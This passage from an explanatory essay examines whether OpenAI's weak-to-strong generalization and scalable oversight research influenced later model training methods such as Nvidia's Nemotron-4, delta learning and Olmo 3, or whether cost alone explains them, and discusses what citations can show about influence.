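A second line of safety work, scalable oversight, also predates December 2023. It aims to help people supervise models on tasks they can't easily judge alone. Burns and colleagues trace it to proposals from 2018, such as having models criticise one another's answers or break a problem into parts a person can check. They distinguish it from their own approach, which leaves the supervisor weak and relies on the student to generalise beyond the supervision.

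### Who cites the weak-to-strong paper

Nvidia gives OpenAI's paper the clearest credit. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* introduces its alignment loop as "inspired by weak-to-strong generalization" and cites Burns and colleagues. After describing how the first student surpassed Mixtral, the report concludes that "we can elicit strong capabilities with weak supervision", which is almost exactly the subtitle of OpenAI's paper.

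Nvidia also drew on earlier safety work, sometimes without describing it as safety work. It credits its two-stage alignment procedure to the InstructGPT paper, which also supplied most of the prompt categories for its human evaluation. To improve the model's knowledge of science and logic, Nvidia trained it on part of PRM800K. This dataset came from a 2023 OpenAI project in which people marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Burns and colleagues count that project as scalable oversight.

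Geng and colleagues, who developed delta learning, cite the weak-to-strong paper in two places. At the end of their introduction, they cite it to support a possible future use of their method, training superhuman models with preference labels on human-quality answers. In the related-work section, they cite it as an example of research into supervising models beyond human ability.

Geng and colleagues give more direct credit to two papers from 2024, which they say motivated their own. One, by Jihan Yao and colleagues, trained models on pairs in which both answers were wrong but the chosen one was closer to the truth. The other, by Wenhong Zhu and colleagues, is about weak-to-strong preference optimization, a method that takes its name from the weak-to-strong literature. The safety research therefore plausibly influenced delta learning indirectly, through Zhu's paper.

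The Allen Institute used delta learning for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 paper's bibliography lists the delta learning paper and Nvidia's report, but not the paper by Burns and colleagues.

| Work | Use of the weak-to-strong paper | Earlier safety research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (model report, 2024) | Inspiration | InstructGPT, as the standard method; step-by-step oversight, as training data |
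| Delta learning (research paper, 2025) | Background and possible future use | InstructGPT, as background; scalable oversight, as a future use |
| Olmo 3 (model report, 2025) | Not cited | Step-by-step oversight; a 2020 OpenAI paper on human feedback |
| Wu and Sahai (theory paper, 2025) | Source of the problem studied | None in their survey of related research |

Only two rows describe released models, and one credits the research while the other doesn't, so the table can't show how often developers credit it. Both developers are unusually open about their methods, so the sample provides no evidence about companies that publish system cards with few references. The delta learning and theory papers are academic work, which is expected to survey the literature in a way that a model report is not.

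Developers sometimes credit other safety research instead. DeepSeek's report on V3 says the company used constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers against written principles, for questions with no checkable answer. V3 supplied the judgements itself by voting on answers. DeepSeek says this considerably improved the model in subjective evaluations. The company therefore used a safety method to improve performance, although the teacher and student were the same model.

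### The argument that safety research made models more capable

On one view, research meant to make future models safe gave developers ideas they could use immediately to improve their products. Burns and colleagues partly expected this. They list practical usefulness as an advantage of their approach, because a way to align GPT-4 with only GPT-3-level supervision would make it "more convenient to align models today". They hoped later methods would be good enough to use.

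Nemotron-4 is the best evidence that someone acted on the idea. Nvidia released the model openly and promoted it as a source of synthetic data for training other models, so any benefit from the procedure could have spread beyond Nvidia. The 2023 paper's results may also have eased a reasonable worry that a weak teacher would hold back a strong student, but Nvidia doesn't say in its report whether they affected its decision.

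Some later researchers have adopted the idea as a way to increase capability. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) calls it a "promising paradigm for scaling large language models", one that needs neither human feedback nor a separate reward model, and goes on to describe its own method as a possible pathway to artificial general intelligence. The method compares a weak model before and after alignment:

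implicit reward = log-probability after alignment − log-probability before alignment

A positive value means that alignment made the text more likely. The weak model favours such text when it writes samples, which removes some of the noise from its ordinary output, and the stronger model trains on those samples. This consistently improved results across several model families in the paper's experiments. The supervision of superhuman systems, the reason for the 2023 experiment, doesn't appear in the paper's summary.

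People had the same argument about learning from human preferences. Critics said the technique had made language models more useful and profitable, and so had sped up the arrival of dangerous ones. In a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his decision to work on the method. He argued that its commercial effect was small because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

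The InstructGPT results are evidence for both positions. People preferred answers from the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters, so the whole training procedure made a large difference to users. But that comparison, too, includes the effect of finetuning on example answers.

### The argument that cost would have been enough

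The opposing view is that developers would have used weaker models even without the safety research, because they were cheap and available. This must be right about the oldest practices, at least with respect to the 2023 paper. It was published in December of that year, so it can't have caused OpenAI to filter GPT-3's training text with a logistic regression in 2020 or to give InstructGPT a 6B reward model in 2022.

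The reasons developers gave at the time were also practical. Even Nvidia, which credits the safety research, begins its account of synthetic data by saying that existing datasets with permissive licences were becoming inadequate and that collecting good data from people was slow and expensive. Those problems explain why Nvidia wanted a model to write its data. Mixtral's licence helps explain why Nvidia chose that model, since many stronger models came with terms that restricted the use of their output.

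Geng and colleagues present delta learning as a simpler and cheaper alternative to relying on strong models, and they mention superhuman models in only one sentence.

A company training its best model yet has no better model of its own to learn from. It can use people, programs that check answers, other companies' models and its own weaker models. Meta was in this position with Llama 3 405B, and it used smaller and earlier Llama models that it already had. This choice can be explained without a theory of weak-to-strong generalization.

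Weak labels are also cheap enough to use in bulk, and Wu and Sahai prove that quantity can make up for very poor quality. In their model, a teacher learns from n correct labels and then labels a larger set of m examples for the student, where

m = n^u, with u greater than 1

For example, with n = 10,000 correct labels and u = 1.5, the student gets m = 1,000,000 weak ones. The proof covers a teacher whose accuracy approaches that of random guessing as n grows. If m is too small, the student ends up guessing too, but if m grows fast enough, the student's accuracy approaches 100%. Under some conditions, the same student would have failed if it had trained directly on the n correct labels, so a developer would do better to use those labels to train a weak teacher.

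A simpler calculation shows that nearly random labels can still be informative. If 10,000 independent labels for one yes-or-no question are each correct with probability 51%, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A weak model's errors aren't independent, and Wu and Sahai don't assume that they are in their proof. Their student could reproduce the teacher exactly, errors included, but its features make the correct pattern more prominent than the teacher's features do. Their result applies to linear classifiers with idealised data, so a developer can't use it to work out how many weak labels a language model needs.

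Two papers from 2026 use the vocabulary of the safety research for a practical problem that developers would want to solve for economic reasons alone. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* runs reinforcement learning on a small model and transfers the resulting change in its probabilities to a larger one. Two of the students, R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B, were already better than the small teacher and still improved. One of the paper's main questions is whether this method achieves higher accuracy with less compute than reinforcement learning on the large model. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* tests the transfer of skills from a weaker model to its successor, a situation developers face with each new generation.

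Cost explains most of the practices better than the safety research does, including all those that came before December 2023. For Nemotron-4, the two explanations are compatible. The price of human data gave Nvidia a reason to use synthetic data, and the safety research may have given the company a reason to expect that a student would surpass its teacher and could then replace it.

### What citations can and can't show

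A missing citation is weak evidence that an idea had no influence. Meta's Llama 3 report doesn't cite Christiano's 2017 paper, even though Meta trained a reward model on human preferences. The Olmo 3 report cites neither that paper nor InstructGPT, and its reference for learning from human feedback is the 2020 OpenAI paper. Both projects presumably owe something to the earlier work. Once a method becomes standard, authors tend to cite a recent version of it, the software they used, or nothing.

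Geng and colleagues cite Nvidia's Nemotron-4 report in their introduction as an example of the common belief that strong data builds strong models, referring to its filtering of training examples. They do not mention there that Nemotron-4 had a weak first teacher, or that Nvidia credited the weak-to-strong paper.

A citation is also limited evidence that a paper influenced the work. Authors often choose references after the work is finished, and a well-known paper can provide a convenient name for something they would have done anyway. Nvidia's statement that the paper inspired its approach is stronger evidence than an ordinary citation, but it is a brief account by the people involved and doesn't cover what they would have done otherwise.

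Better evidence would include dated design documents or interviews that show what a team was considering before it read the research and what it changed afterwards. Matching technical details could also help. A developer might choose a small teacher just to save money, but that motive would be unlikely to lead to the same auxiliary confidence loss, with the same rising weight and adjustable threshold. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 report lacks such matching details, since it uses neither the confidence loss nor performance gap recovered (PGR).

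To show that the research made a model more capable, a developer would also have to compare the borrowed method with the one it would otherwise have used. Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 came close to such a test, since its method came directly from weak-to-strong research, but it showed no clear gain. OpenAI is best placed to provide a positive example, but it hasn't said whether the 2023 research led to the methods it used for GPT-4.5.
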